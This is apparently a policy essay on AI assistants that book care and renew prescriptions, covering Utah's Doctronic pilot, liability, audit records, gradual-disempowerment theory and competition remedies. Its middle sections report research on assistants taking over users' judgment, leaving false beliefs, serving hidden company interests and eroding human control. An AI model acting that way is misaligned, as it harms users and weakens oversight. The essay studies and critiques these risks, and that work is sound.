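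A draft Utah law from November 2026 sets a stricter standard for clinicians. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), a "meaningful review" would require a licensed provider to evaluate the specific output before it reaches the patient, with the authority to change or reject it. Checking a sample wouldn't count, nor would a review by someone with too little time or information. The later phases of the Doctronic programme would not meet this standard, so software working that way could operate only under a special agreement with the state. A patient's tap on "approve" is even further from meeting it, since most patients can't judge a prescription even with plenty of time.

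### Laws written for human intermediaries

The US federal Anti-Kickback Statute makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully pay or accept anything of value for referring patients or recommending services that a federal health programme covers. It applies to companies as well as people, so a company that runs an AI assistant could be liable if it took illegal payments for sending Medicare patients to a pharmacy. Some fees are acceptable. In 2019, the health department's inspector general issued a favourable opinion on an online directory that charged clinicians per click or booking, with fees set in advance at market value.

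The federal Anti-Kickback Statute fits an integrated company less well, because a company that owns both the assistant and the clinic can profit from a referral without either paying the other a kickback. The statute also generally doesn't cover visits that patients pay for themselves, though some states have broader laws.

The federal self-referral law, known as the Stark Law, bars physicians from referring Medicare patients for certain services, including laboratory tests and outpatient drugs, to businesses with which they or their close relatives have a financial relationship, unless an exception applies. A violation doesn't require intent. Because the law covers only referrals by physicians, an AI assistant's suggestion of a pharmacy wouldn't by itself trigger it. The law could still apply when an employed doctor signs the prescription, although it has exceptions for many employment arrangements.

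Many states also restrict the corporate practice of medicine, which means a business without a medical licence may not employ doctors or control their clinical decisions. Companies often comply by having a doctor own the practice and selling it management services. These rules protect a doctor's judgment from commercial pressure, but they offer less protection if the company's software makes the decision and the doctor only signs off on it. Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* notes that most state laws on medicine and pharmacy assume a licensed human issues the prescription. Utah had to waive such requirements for Doctronic, and the federal drug regulator signalled it wouldn't intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

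### Who answers for an injury

Under Utah's agreement, injured patients can sue Doctronic. But the state's AI office later found that the company had written in its terms of service that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and had capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The office proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. It argued that Doctronic was in practice exercising the kind of clinical judgment for which a doctor could be sued.

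The draft law would go further by treating anyone who controls a system as a health care provider if the system acts before a clinician reviews its decision. A patient could recover the full damages from any one of them, which would prevent each company in a chain from blaming the next. A clinician who followed a wrong AI output would be presumed to have acted properly unless a reasonable provider would have caught the error. That is fair to a doctor whom the software misled, but it would give doctors less reason to look for mistakes.

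Liability can also discourage doctors from disagreeing with AI. Nonalgorithmic describes a study in which 652 adults judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. The share who sided with the patient was 56.3 percent when no AI was involved and 72.9 percent when an AI system had flagged the bleed. A doctor who expects this reaction may go along with the software even when it seems wrong. In a second study, about 75 percent sided against a radiologist who had read the scan only after the AI flagged it, compared with 53 percent for one who had also read it beforehand. This gives doctors a reason to form their own opinion before seeing the AI's.

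### What a usable audit record would contain

The draft law would require hospitals to state in writing, for every AI tool, which version is running, which patients it serves, when a clinician must review it, who learns of failures and who is legally responsible. These statements describe the tool in general, so an auditor investigating one patient's visit would also need a record of what happened at each stage.

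| What the record should contain | What an auditor could learn |
|---|---|
| The model's version, instructions and available tools | Whether an update or an instruction changed the decision |
| Records the assistant read, and those it failed to reach | Whether it relied on an incomplete history |
| Every supplier it found, their order, those it left out, and any commission or shared ownership | Whether money may have influenced the choice |
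| The exact screen the patient approved | What the patient agreed to |
| Each reviewer's name and employer, the information they saw, the time they took and any changes they made | Whether the review was independent and came before the action |
| The data each stage sent and received | Where an error entered the chain |
| Later side effects, complaints and corrections | Whether the decision turned out well |

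Doctronic has to log every decision point and make the log available for review. But the agreement exempts its software from telehealth providers' usual duty to give patients their medical records. A patient who suspects a mistake would be better off with their own copy.

The company also shouldn't be the only one able to verify the log. Pharmacies and outside clinics can keep their own copies of what they sent and received. To cover the other entries, the company could send a regulator a daily cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the whole log. If anyone later changed an entry, the log would no longer match the code. The regulator wouldn't have to store any health data unless it opened an investigation.

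Even with a complete log, an auditor may not be able to tell why the model chose one clinic over another, because the reasons a model writes down can differ from what determined its answer. The auditor could test what influenced the choice by rerunning the request with one fact changed, such as the commission or the clinic's owner. Because a model's answers can vary between runs, the auditor would have to repeat the test many times. The company would also have to keep the old version of the model available.

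## How convenience could become a loss of human control

A patient who approves one booking without reading it gives up very little control. It would matter more if most people did this for most of what they buy, and if clinics and shops then competed to be chosen by AI assistants instead of to please customers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies through many such small steps, without any AI system seizing power or anyone planning it.

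### Six premises

The argument has six premises:

1. Large systems such as the economy, culture and the state broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. Two things keep these systems serving people. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy. The systems also need people's work and cooperation: a government needs taxpayers, and an army needs soldiers, who can refuse an order.
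3. If AI does more of the work and the thinking, people lose some of both kinds of influence.
4. Some systems already reward harmful behaviour, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively. A clinic that earns more by prescribing more, for instance, could use AI to find more occasions to prescribe.
5. Influence over one system can be turned against people in another. Tobacco companies used their money for decades to shape both laws and public attitudes.
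6. If several systems drift away from people's interests together, people could become unable to obtain resources or affect decisions. Kulveit and colleagues think this could be permanent and could even lead to human extinction.

History gives some support to the second and third premises. Governments funded by oil revenue need less tax from their citizens, and research suggests they also listen to their citizens less. The sixth premise has no precedent, because even the most brutal governments of the past needed people to run them.

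The fifth premise complicates some obvious remedies. If AI took over most paid work and a state taxed the profits to support everyone, citizens would depend on the state for their income, but the state would no longer depend on their taxes.

### What happens to consumer choice

Kulveit and colleagues count consumer choice among the ways people deliberately control the economy, since shoppers can boycott a company or buy goods that match their values. They think ordinary purchases matter even more, because companies decide what to produce based on them. They put consumer spending at about 70 percent of US economic output. In their view, people still make the decisions behind most economic activity, and automated systems for recommendations, trading and logistics make only a small share.

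AI could weaken this control in two ways. People who lose their wages have less to spend, and people who keep their income may let AI decide how to spend it. An assistant that arranges medical visits mainly takes over spending decisions, but the worst outcomes in the paper depend heavily on lost wages, because people who still have money can spend it elsewhere. Service bundles can therefore illustrate only part of the argument. A patient who lets an assistant pick the pharmacy is far from losing all influence over the economy.

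### From errands to standing instructions

Delegation starts with single tasks, such as booking one appointment. A rising share of purchases and bookings completed by assistants would show that delegation is spreading. In EY's *AI Sentiment Index Study Wave 2*, 13 percent of Canadian respondents said they had used AI that acted for them without human intervention in the past six months, and 10 percent said they had used AI agents to buy products. Respondents may have understood these questions quite differently from one another. EY also advises companies on AI.

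People may then hand over a decision permanently. "Renew my tablets" is a single task, but "keep my prescriptions filled from the best pharmacy" lets the assistant choose the pharmacy every month. Checking whether this is happening would require data on how many orders assistants place under standing instructions and how often people revise those instructions, since someone who changes pharmacy after a price rise is still in charge. Google's payment protocol already allows such arrangements, but there is little public evidence of how people use them.

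### What people hand over in conversation

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about people who let an assistant make personal decisions. It analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic, and the other two had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*.

The researchers looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, with moral judgments that weren't their own, or with actions that went against their values. Transcripts rarely show what someone values, so the researchers mostly rated the potential for these outcomes. One Claude model removed mostly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe.

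| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential for false beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that a user had adopted false beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| The same, healthcare and wellness | About 5% |
| The same, software development | Below 1% |

In the most worrying cases of delegation, users asked Claude what to do at every turn and sent messages exactly as it had written them. Some later regretted it and said "it wasn't me". Severe cases were rare, but at the same rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for false beliefs.

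These rates are rough. The grading model came within one level of human raters more than 95 percent of the time, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale, since a grader that rated every conversation mild would be off by more than one level only on the severe cases. The data come from one company's assistant, and other assistants have different users. Sharma and colleagues also saw each conversation separately, so they couldn't tell whether a person became more dependent over several months, or regretted a decision and never came back to say so.

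The study also provides little evidence about errands. Its grading scheme treats help with low-stakes tasks as harmless, so a household could let Claude do all its shopping and still score zero. The data predate the personal assistants that the large AI companies began releasing in mid-2026.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is unclear. People who rate conversations aren't typical users, and they may have become more willing to discuss personal problems.

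### Losing the means to judge

After a few years of delegating to an assistant, people may no longer be able to tell whether it is serving them well. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, expect people to have fewer and fewer chances to check products and sellers for themselves. The UK's competition authority has warned that over-reliance could lead consumers to stop scrutinising automated decisions, according to a summary on daily.dev.

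People can lose a skill without losing control. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. Someone using GPS can still see whether they have arrived. A patient who has forgotten how to search an insurer's directory can also tell whether an appointment took place, but may not know that another clinic would have charged half as much.

A good way to test whether relying on assistants weakens people's judgment would be to ask long-term users and similar non-users to find a suitable clinic on their own, then show both groups an assistant's recommendation with a planted flaw. If the long-term users did worse at both tasks, they would have lost some of their ability to judge. After Polish clinics introduced AI, doctors found fewer growths when working without it, but this is only indirect evidence about patients and shoppers. There is more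 evidence that people lack information. Few people who discussed e-books with a persuasive chatbot could tell which ones it was promoting, and employers overlooked large markups on drugs even with expert advisers.

### When the ordinary route closes

People can keep control by avoiding the assistant, but only while they have another way to get things done. Suppose a clinic pays $4,000 a month for somebody to answer the phone. With 800 calls a month, each costs $5. If most patients switch to assistants and only 100 still call, each call costs $40, and the clinic may close the line. The remaining callers would then have to use an assistant because most other patients chose to.

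Similarly, Kulveit and colleagues think that people who don't use AI may find it increasingly hard to take part in culture, until some activities become impractical without it, much as people need lawyers to deal with the legal system. But people can dismiss a lawyer and hire another, so needing AI doesn't have to mean needing one company's AI.

Signs of this step would include clinics that close their phone lines, charge extra for phone bookings or reserve their best appointments for assistants. The step seems to be mostly a prediction so far. Patients can still phone clinics, and software that answers the calls may even make it cheaper to keep the lines open. However, it is easier to keep a way of booking without an assistant than to rebuild one. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, has warned that harms from assistants will become harder to manage once they are heavily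 integrated into daily life, according to the law firm Wiggin's *Advanced AI Assistants*.

### When suppliers serve the assistant

Suppliers may change what they offer to suit the software that chooses between them. Suppose 1,000 people a month look for a doctor in a town. A clinic could offer longer consultations for an extra $3,000 a month, and this would attract 10 percent of the people who compare clinics themselves. Each new patient is worth $50 to the clinic. If everybody compares clinics, longer consultations bring in

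1,000 × 10% × $50 = $5,000,

so they are worth offering. Now suppose half of these people leave the choice to assistants that consider only price and waiting time. The longer consultations bring in just $2,500, and the clinic drops them. In this example, that happens once more than 40 percent of people delegate. The people who still compare clinics lose the longer consultations too.

Assistants could also improve what clinics offer. If assistants compared clinics' infection rates, which patients rarely look up, clinics would have more reason to reduce infections. The outcome depends on whether the assistants measure what patients care about.

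Suppliers have begun to adapt. E-Commerce Times' *How AI Agents Are Rewiring Market Power and Brand Visibility* (2026) describes brands rethinking their marketing to stay visible to assistants. In *Don't Let AI Become the Internet's Gatekeeper*, Sine (2026) notes that some licensing deals between AI companies and news publishers help those publishers appear prominently in answers. Sine is an executive at GoDaddy, which sells website names and hosting and so benefits when people keep visiting websites. These are changes in marketing and distribution. A clinic or shop that dropped something its customers valued because assistants ignored it would be stronger evidence.

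### Who would hold the control

People who worry about losing control to AI may fear that a few companies, a government or nobody will be in control. These outcomes have different causes, but they can look the same to a patient whose AI assistant no longer offers a certain clinic.

A few companies would have control if they could decide what assistants offer and users couldn't easily leave. If one of these companies removed a clinic from the options its assistant offers, somebody could find out which company had done it, and a court or regulator could order that company to restore the clinic.

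A government could get the same result by giving orders to the companies. It might require assistants to refuse certain medical bookings, or to report who had asked for one. Such orders are more powerful when an assistant covers a whole service chain. According to Stanford HAI, a research institute, an assistant that links several services could expose payment details and appointment histories that no single app could have accessed. Having many assistant companies would help less here, because a law can apply to all of them. However, a secret request is harder to keep secret among 20 companies than among three.

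No human would be in control if many AI systems responded to each other and nobody could change the overall result. An assistant might rank clinics by waiting time, the clinics' software might shorten consultations to move up the ranking, and an insurer's software might cut its payments to match the shorter visits. Each manager could change one system but might lose business by doing so alone. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and involving many AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI may work too fast and on too large a scale for people to oversee closely.

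A remedy for one of these problems can make another worse. A regulator with the power to inspect and correct every assistant could stop companies from abusing their position, but a later government could use the same power to control what people see and buy.

### The case for fearing coercion

The Open Markets Institute, a group that campaigns against monopolies, makes the strongest political case for concern. Its November 2026 report *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway*, summarised by Colville, warns that a few companies could come to decide what people buy, which news they see and how they communicate.

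These companies would have political power because they could influence opinion by choosing and presenting information, and could put pressure on people or governments by threatening their access to essential services. A company whose assistant handles a household's prescriptions, payments and dealings with public offices would have far more to threaten than a search engine company does. Colville accepts that personal assistants could free up time for family, hobbies and work, and that the dangers would be smaller if users could easily switch.

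The Open Markets Institute had raised the same concern in June, when its senior fellow Sally Hubbard asked in the report *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* how users could know that an assistant wasn't filtering political information to serve hidden interests. Hubbard starts from the legal meaning of "agent", someone who acts for another person and owes that person certain duties. Most people assume their AI agent works for them, but the company that controls it may earn its money from advertisers or sellers.

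Influence over information seems the more immediate danger because most people may not notice it, as in the e-book experiment. Open coercion would be obvious to everyone whose prescriptions stopped, and it would give regulators and rivals a chance to respond. The threat is credible only if people have no other quick way to get their medicine. Colville thinks commercial pressure will "almost certainly" push dominant companies towards harmful behaviour. That is more plausible for high commissions and biased rankings, which make money, than for political threats, which could lead a company to lose its customers and its legal protection.

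### Assistants that answer only to the user

Kapoor and colleagues propose "agent advocates", assistants that represent only the user, unlike platform agents, which follow the business interests of the company that controls them. A platform agent between a patient and a clinic can take something from both. An advocate would act for the patient, as a lawyer does. It could run on the patient's own device or an encrypted private server, so the patient would control the data.

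An AI advocate could compare every clinic it can reach, negotiate with the clinic's own representative and switch the patient to a better booking service. Small companies could offer advocates without first building a large platform. But Kapoor and colleagues think these companies would need capable AI models that the platforms don't control, because a platform could withdraw its model from an advocate that cost it revenue.

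Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge several objections. Developers don't yet know how to guarantee that an AI system stays loyal to its user. A company that starts by serving users may later find it more profitable to serve advertisers. Many earlier attempts to reduce the power of large platforms failed, and people may prefer a platform's assistant because it works better with the services they already use. Kapoor and colleagues reply that there are many positions between the two extremes, and that any move towards the user would help.

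Even if assistants were perfectly loyal, users could still lose the ability to judge, and clinics could still close their phone lines. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that loyal assistants don't solve problems that arise when many AI systems interact. If every assistant ranked clinics by the same incomplete data, consultations could become shorter even though each assistant did its best for its user. Loyal assistants mainly protect people from control by companies, though they may also help against government control if they keep data on the user's device.

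### Reasons to doubt the argument

People who delegate to an assistant still have their money, their votes and the right to stop. They can also get governments to act, as the European Commission did when it ordered Meta to readmit rival assistants to WhatsApp. These powers are a good reason not to treat disempowerment as inevitable. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that people can keep voting and buying while their votes and purchases influence less and less. That reply is stronger for purchases than for votes, because an assistant that picks the pharmacy has already replaced a consumer's choice, while elections still depend on people.

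Competition may also restrain the companies. CERRE, a European think tank on regulation, has argued that assistants could disrupt the companies that now control consumers' access to digital services. But companies compete to offer what users like, and users may like being told what to do. Sharma and colleagues found that people gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. Users who showed signs of having acted against their own values gave lower ratings, so competition probably works better against harms that people notice.

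Anthropic's training may not correct this by itself. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that scores possible answers during training. They used 360 invented conversations designed to get Claude to take over a user's judgment. Choosing the answers that the model scored highest did not much change how often Claude did so.

Delegation can also give people more control over their lives. Somebody who can't read an insurer's forms, or who works whenever the clinic's phone line is open, may get care only because an assistant arranges it. Sharma and colleagues accept that relying on an expert, such as a doctor, isn't harmful in itself. A fair measure of disempowerment would therefore include the people who gain access as well as those who stop making their own choices.

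The argument's most serious weakness is that it gives no rate or threshold. Kulveit and colleagues list the point at which human influence becomes "critically compromised" as an open research question. Without a defined threshold, almost any increase in AI use can seem to confirm the theory. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that technological progress will continue without interruption.

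RAND's *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* recommends measuring how often AI reduces the number of people in a "decisive coalition", a group whose agreement is enough to settle a matter. Policymakers could then require a minimum number of people for important decisions. If a prescription renewal once needed a doctor and a pharmacist and now needs only the pharmacist, the number has fallen from two to one. This makes the loss of control measurable, but someone still has to decide how many people are enough. The number also doesn't show how carefully people review a decision, and two people who approve every renewal without checking it may protect a patient less than one who checks.

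Thresholds can also be calculated for particular services. In the example of the clinic with longer consultations, the threshold was 40 percent. It would be higher if longer consultations cost less and lower if they attracted fewer patients. Society therefore probably has no single tipping point, and some services could change long before others.

### Which steps need a dominant company

Most of the steps could happen even if many assistants competed. If one company dominates, the steps are harder to reverse and somebody has the power to exploit them.

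| Step | With many competing assistants | What a dominant company could add |
|---|---|---|
| Delegating single tasks | Likely, because it saves time | It can make its assistant the default |
| Delegating standing decisions | Likely for routine purchases | It can make instructions hard to review |
| Losing skill and information | Possible, though a second assistant can reveal alternatives | It can hide the same alternatives from most users |
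| Closing the ordinary route | Possible once most customers use some assistant | Its assistant can become the only practical route |
| Suppliers designing for assistants | Possible if assistants measure the same things | It can set the criteria and change them at will |
| Political coercion by a company | Unlikely, because users can go elsewhere | It can threaten access to several services at once |

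People can have less choice than the number of competing brands suggests. If two assistants use the same AI models or booking intermediary, both may overlook the same clinic, and a patient who consults both would take the second answer as confirmation of the first.

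## Remedies and what they cost

Governments can make an assistant easier to leave, help others compete with it, or limit how far it can favour its owner. They have tried most of these remedies in other industries, including banking, air travel and pharmacies. The results have been mixed, and some remedies lose part of the savings from joining the stages.

### Access for rivals and suppliers

An access duty requires a company that controls a stage to let outsiders use it on the same terms as its own services. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) puts such a duty on Google and Apple as the makers of phone operating systems, and the European Commission enforces it. *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (Scott Morton, 2026) lists four things an assistant needs from a phone. The user must be able to call up the assistant, and the assistant must be able to see what the user is doing, act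 inside other apps and use the phone's own computing power. Google kept important Android features of all four kinds for itself. For example, only one assistant at a time could read the data that apps store centrally on the phone.

On 16 July 2026 the Commission ordered Google to give rival assistants equal access. Google has until 1 August 2027 to carry out most of the measures, according to *Reaching tipping point*, a note by Hausfeld, a law firm that mainly represents claimants in competition cases. The order has no measurable results yet.

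British open banking has a longer record. In 2017 the Competition and Markets Authority ordered the nine largest banks to build a common interface that lets authorised companies read a customer's account and start payments if the customer agrees. The body that runs the system counted more than 15 million users by July 2025. Most seem to have kept their bank and added a service, since only about a million accounts a year move through the UK's switching service. An access duty for assistants might similarly bring patients more services without making the largest assistant much smaller.

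In a 2025 paper in the *Journal of Financial Economics*, Tania Babina and colleagues found that open banking policies increased investment in financial start-ups. But in their model, when lenders can see account data, people who are expensive to serve or don't want to share their data may pay more for credit. Patients who kept their records private could likewise pay more for insurance.

The main objection is security. Google warned that giving outside apps deep system permissions would bypass safeguards in the phone's hardware (Siddiqui, 2026, *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features*). In open banking, a regulator authorises each company, and customers can get refunds for payments they didn't approve. Similar rules for assistants would reduce the danger but make entry more expensive for small companies. A platform can also formally comply but scare users off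 with repeated warnings. According to Scott Morton, the draft measures for Android tried to prevent this by holding rivals' consent screens to the same standard as Google's.

### Moving memory and permissions

A portability rule would require a provider to export a user's memories, settings and list of connected accounts in a form another assistant can use. The permissions can't simply be copied, so each hospital would have to issue a new token, ideally after a single approval covering all the user's connections.

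EU data protection law, which national authorities enforce, already gives people a right to take their data with them. That right covers data the person provided, but generally not what a company has inferred from it. The DMA requires more of the largest platforms, including continuous access to the data. The European Commission's *DMA Review* counts around 40 outside developers that use the platforms' portability interfaces. This shows that the interfaces work, but not how many people have switched.

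The evidence from telephone numbers is better. US mobile customers gained the right to keep their number when changing providers in November 2003. Minjung Park reported in the *Journal of Industrial Economics* in 2011 that prices fell afterward by about 1 percent for plans with the fewest minutes and about 7 percent for those with the most. Customers who stayed with their provider could benefit too, because providers had to keep them from leaving.

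An assistant's memory is much more sensitive than a telephone number. A thief who tricked a user into exporting it could get years of health questions in one file. A transfer can also copy mistakes into the new assistant, such as a family member's allergy recorded as the user's own.

### Choosing the default

A choice screen makes a phone or computer ask its user which service to use instead of starting with the maker's own. In 2009, the European Commission got Microsoft to offer one for web browsers. By November 2010, people had downloaded 84 million browsers through it. Microsoft then left the screen out of a Windows update for 14 months, so about 15 million users never saw it. The Commission fined the company €561 million for this in 2013. So even a simple rule needs somebody to check that the company follows it.

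Choice screens work best when users already know a good alternative. After a 2017 settlement with Russia's competition authority, Google offered Android users there a choice of search engine. Yandex, a popular Russian search engine, went from under 40 percent of Android searches in early 2017 to about half by the end of 2018, though its other efforts may explain part of the increase. By contrast, hardly any American Google users chose Bing when Allcott and colleagues made them pick a default.

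The DMA brought back choice screens for browsers and search engines in 2024. The Commission reports that smaller services such as Ecosia and DuckDuckGo gained users, but it relies partly on those companies' figures and doesn't give their market shares.

A choice screen for assistants would probably help ChatGPT more than an unknown newcomer. It takes users little more than a moment. A trial period, which worked better than a choice screen in the search experiment, might help newcomers more.

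### Fair ranking and disclosure

A company that owns both an AI assistant and clinics closely resembles an airline that owns a booking system. In the early 1980s, American Airlines and United Airlines owned the two computer systems that most US travel agents used, and they gave their own flights better places on the screen. Federal rules banned this from 1984, but the US Department of Transportation found in 1988 that the owners still won extra bookings from agents who used their systems. The government ended the rules in 2004, after the airlines had sold the systems.

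A similar rule for assistants would ban a company from using ownership as a reason to rank its own clinic higher. The company could get round it by choosing criteria that suit its clinic. For instance, it could rank clinics by how fast they confirm a booking, knowing that its own system always answers first. To detect this, a regulator would need access to the assistant, and staff who can test its rankings. A strict ban can also hurt users, since Amazon's shoppers often preferred the offers that Amazon favoured.

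Disclosure is a less burdensome remedy. EU consumer law already requires online marketplaces and comparison sites to tell users when a supplier has paid for a higher ranking. But in the e-book experiment, labels did little to make the chatbot less persuasive. They would be more useful to auditors and journalists than to users such as a patient with a rash.

### A duty of loyalty

A legal duty of loyalty would require the company behind an assistant to put the user's interests before its own when the assistant recommends a supplier. A consumer regulator could enforce the duty, and users could sue. It would put into law the idea that assistants should answer only to their users.

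US retirement advice offers a precedent whose effects have been measured. In 2016 the Department of Labor issued a rule that required brokers to act in the best interest of people saving for retirement. In a 2022 paper in the *Review of Financial Studies*, Mark Egan, Shan Ge and Johnny Tang studied the rule's effect on variable annuities, a retirement product on which insurers often paid brokers more for selling worse versions. They found that sales of high-expense annuities fell by 52 percent. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in 2018, but firms had already begun to adapt.

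This effect is far larger than that of labels in the e-book experiment, probably because the rule changed what brokers could safely recommend. The rule would be harder to apply to an assistant. An annuity's fees are written down, but a clinic can be better for one patient because it is near and for another because it has a good dermatologist. The company could also use its terms of service to define the user's interest narrowly, for example as getting the earliest appointment. If the duty ruled out commissions, a free assistant might have to charge a subscription fee, and some people would lose access.

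### Reviewing mergers

Merger control lets a competition authority examine a purchase before the stages of a service come under one owner. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission or the Department of Justice can either ask a court to block the deal or accept promises about how the company will behave.

Promises not to punish customers for using a competitor are hard to enforce. In 2010 the Department of Justice let Live Nation, a concert promoter, merge with the ticket seller Ticketmaster on condition that the merged company wouldn't punish venues for using another ticket seller. In 2019 the department accused the company of repeatedly breaking that promise, and the company agreed to extend the conditions by more than five years.

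Authorities also have to predict how an industry will develop. The Federal Trade Commission let Amazon complete its purchase of One Medical in February 2023, almost three years before Amazon launched Health AI in the clinic company's app. Blocking every such deal would prevent some savings, such as the lower cable prices that Crawford and colleagues estimated. A company can also avoid merger review by building its own clinics or signing contracts, as Google did with Zocdoc.

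### Separating ownership

A stricter rule would ban the company behind an assistant from owning the clinics or pharmacies it recommends. Arkansas tried this with pharmacies. Its Act 624, passed in April 2025, barred pharmacy benefit managers from holding permits for pharmacies in the state starting in January 2026, and the state's pharmacy board was to enforce it.

Express Scripts and CVS, which had 23 pharmacies in Arkansas, sued. In July 2025, Judge Brian Miller blocked the law before it took effect. He found that it probably violated the US Constitution by discriminating against out-of-state companies and probably conflicted with the federal health programme for military families. The state appealed. The injunction was based on the likely outcome of the lawsuit, so it didn't settle whether states can separate these businesses.

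Because of the injunction, there are no Arkansas prices to compare, so the rise in beer prices after British brewers had to give up pubs is a better guide to the possible cost. The immediate risk for patients in Arkansas was that pharmacies would close before anyone bought them.

Separation also doesn't stop a company from making money from its dealings with outside businesses. Benefit managers earned most of their spread-pricing income on specialty generic drugs from pharmacies they didn't own, and the company running a separated assistant could likewise charge clinics for referring patients to them.

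### Keeping a human route

The last remedy would require clinics, insurers and public offices to keep a way for people to get help without an AI assistant. Health regulators could make this a condition of a licence or a public contract.

Britain has a comparable rule for cash. Since September 2024, its financial regulator has required large banks to check whether an area still has reasonable access to cash and to fill significant gaps. Banks often do so through shared hubs, where customers of different banks can use the same counter. By December 2024, 100 hubs had opened, many of them under an earlier voluntary scheme. According to the consumer group Which?, more than 6,000 bank branches had closed since 2015. The hubs preserve a basic service but don't fully replace those branches.

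Sharing could also make telephone booking affordable. If eight clinics like the one in the earlier example, with 100 callers a month each, shared one $4,000 phone line, each call would cost $5 instead of $40. A clinic could still comply in name only by putting callers on hold for an hour, so the rule would need to limit waiting times.

### How the Digital Markets Act reaches assistants

The DMA applies to companies that the Commission designates as gatekeepers for one of ten kinds of "core platform service", including search engines, operating systems and virtual assistants. The law defines a virtual assistant as software that responds to requests by giving access to other services or controlling devices. Hausfeld's other note, *Regulating artificial intelligence*, argues that this definition could cover ChatGPT and Claude. An assistant that books clinic appointments fits it better than one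 that only answers questions.

A company that meets four numerical thresholds is presumptively a gatekeeper, though it can contest this. The table applies them to ChatGPT.

| Threshold | Requirement | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the company | €7.5 billion in EU turnover in each of three years, or a market value of €75 billion, with the service in at least three EU countries | Met on value: investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion in October 2025 |
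| Consumers | 45 million monthly users in the EU | Met: its search function alone has 159.1 million |
| Businesses | 10,000 EU businesses using the service in a year | Unclear: depends on which businesses count |
| Duration | Both user numbers in each of the last three financial years | Uncertain: about 11 million search users in 2024, but this leaves out other uses |

The figure of 159.1 million comes from *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026). On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under a different law, the Digital Services Act. OpenAI must now assess the risks of ChatGPT's search function, pay for independent audits and give researchers data. The designation doesn't require OpenAI to admit rival services or help users leave.

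Built-in and standalone assistants have different obligations under the DMA. The Commission can regulate Gemini through Android and Google Search, which it has already designated. Google has to open Android to ChatGPT, but OpenAI doesn't have to open ChatGPT to anyone unless the Commission designates it too. ICLE's *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries* adds that many DMA rules target companies that favour their own products, while a new assistant could become a gateway without owning any of the services it recommends.

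How the Commission classifies ChatGPT also matters to clinics. The DMA requires gatekeepers to offer businesses fair terms of access to search engines, app stores and social networks, but not explicitly to virtual assistants. If the Commission designated ChatGPT only as a virtual assistant, OpenAI would have to rank clinics on fair and transparent conditions but could have more freedom over the price of being listed. If the Commission designated it as a search engine, OpenAI would also have to offer fair terms of access.

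The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), published in April, concluded that the Digital Markets Act was "fit for purpose" and needed no amendment. The Commission had designated 23 services by then, none of them a virtual assistant. It promised to assess whether some AI services should count as virtual assistants. Crofts (2026) reports in *AI assistants face EU review for possible 'gatekeeper' designation* that large technology companies were giving the Commission user numbers for their assistants in June.

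The Commission can designate an assistant as a gatekeeper before it meets every threshold. In June it preliminarily found that Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services were gatekeepers even though they didn't meet the numerical thresholds, according to The News International's *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act* (2026). It confirmed the finding in December in *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*. Teresa Ribera, its competition chief, has announced that more investigations into AI and cloud services are "on the way", according to The News International's *EU plans further AI, cloud services scrutiny under DMA* (2026).

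### France, Britain and the United States

In its July 2026 summary, France's competition authority said it was too early to predict how the sector would develop and recommended close monitoring (Autorité de la concurrence, 2026). It wants public authorities to apply existing rules fully so that users can compare offers and make informed choices. It also encourages companies to adopt open standards and make their services interoperable and their users' data portable. These recommendations address entry and exit, but they include no new legal duty for assistants and no call for separate ownership.

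UK law lets the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) write rules for one company at a time. In October 2025 the CMA gave Google "strategic market status" in general search, which allows the CMA to impose such rules on Google. The designation included Google's AI Overviews but left out the Gemini assistant, a decision the CMA kept under review. This approach can fit a remedy to a particular company, but the CMA has to investigate each company before it can act.

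The United States has no general law like the DMA. Federal authorities mostly have to prove a violation in court, as they did against Google over search. States can pass laws for particular industries, as Arkansas did. A court can examine one company's conduct in great detail, but a case may take years, and the court's order binds only the companies in the case.

### Acting early or late

The International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), a US think tank generally sceptical of new competition rules, warns that early regulation could stop AI companies from experimenting before the market has settled. It notes that OpenAI and Anthropic grew quickly despite the advantages of older technology companies, and argues that AI models have weaker network effects than social media because users gain little when others join. The CCIA, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google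 and Meta, also wants the EU to rely on ordinary competition law, according to *Applying the DMA to Generative AI Would Create a Dangerous 'Taxonomy Trap'* (Peters, 2026).

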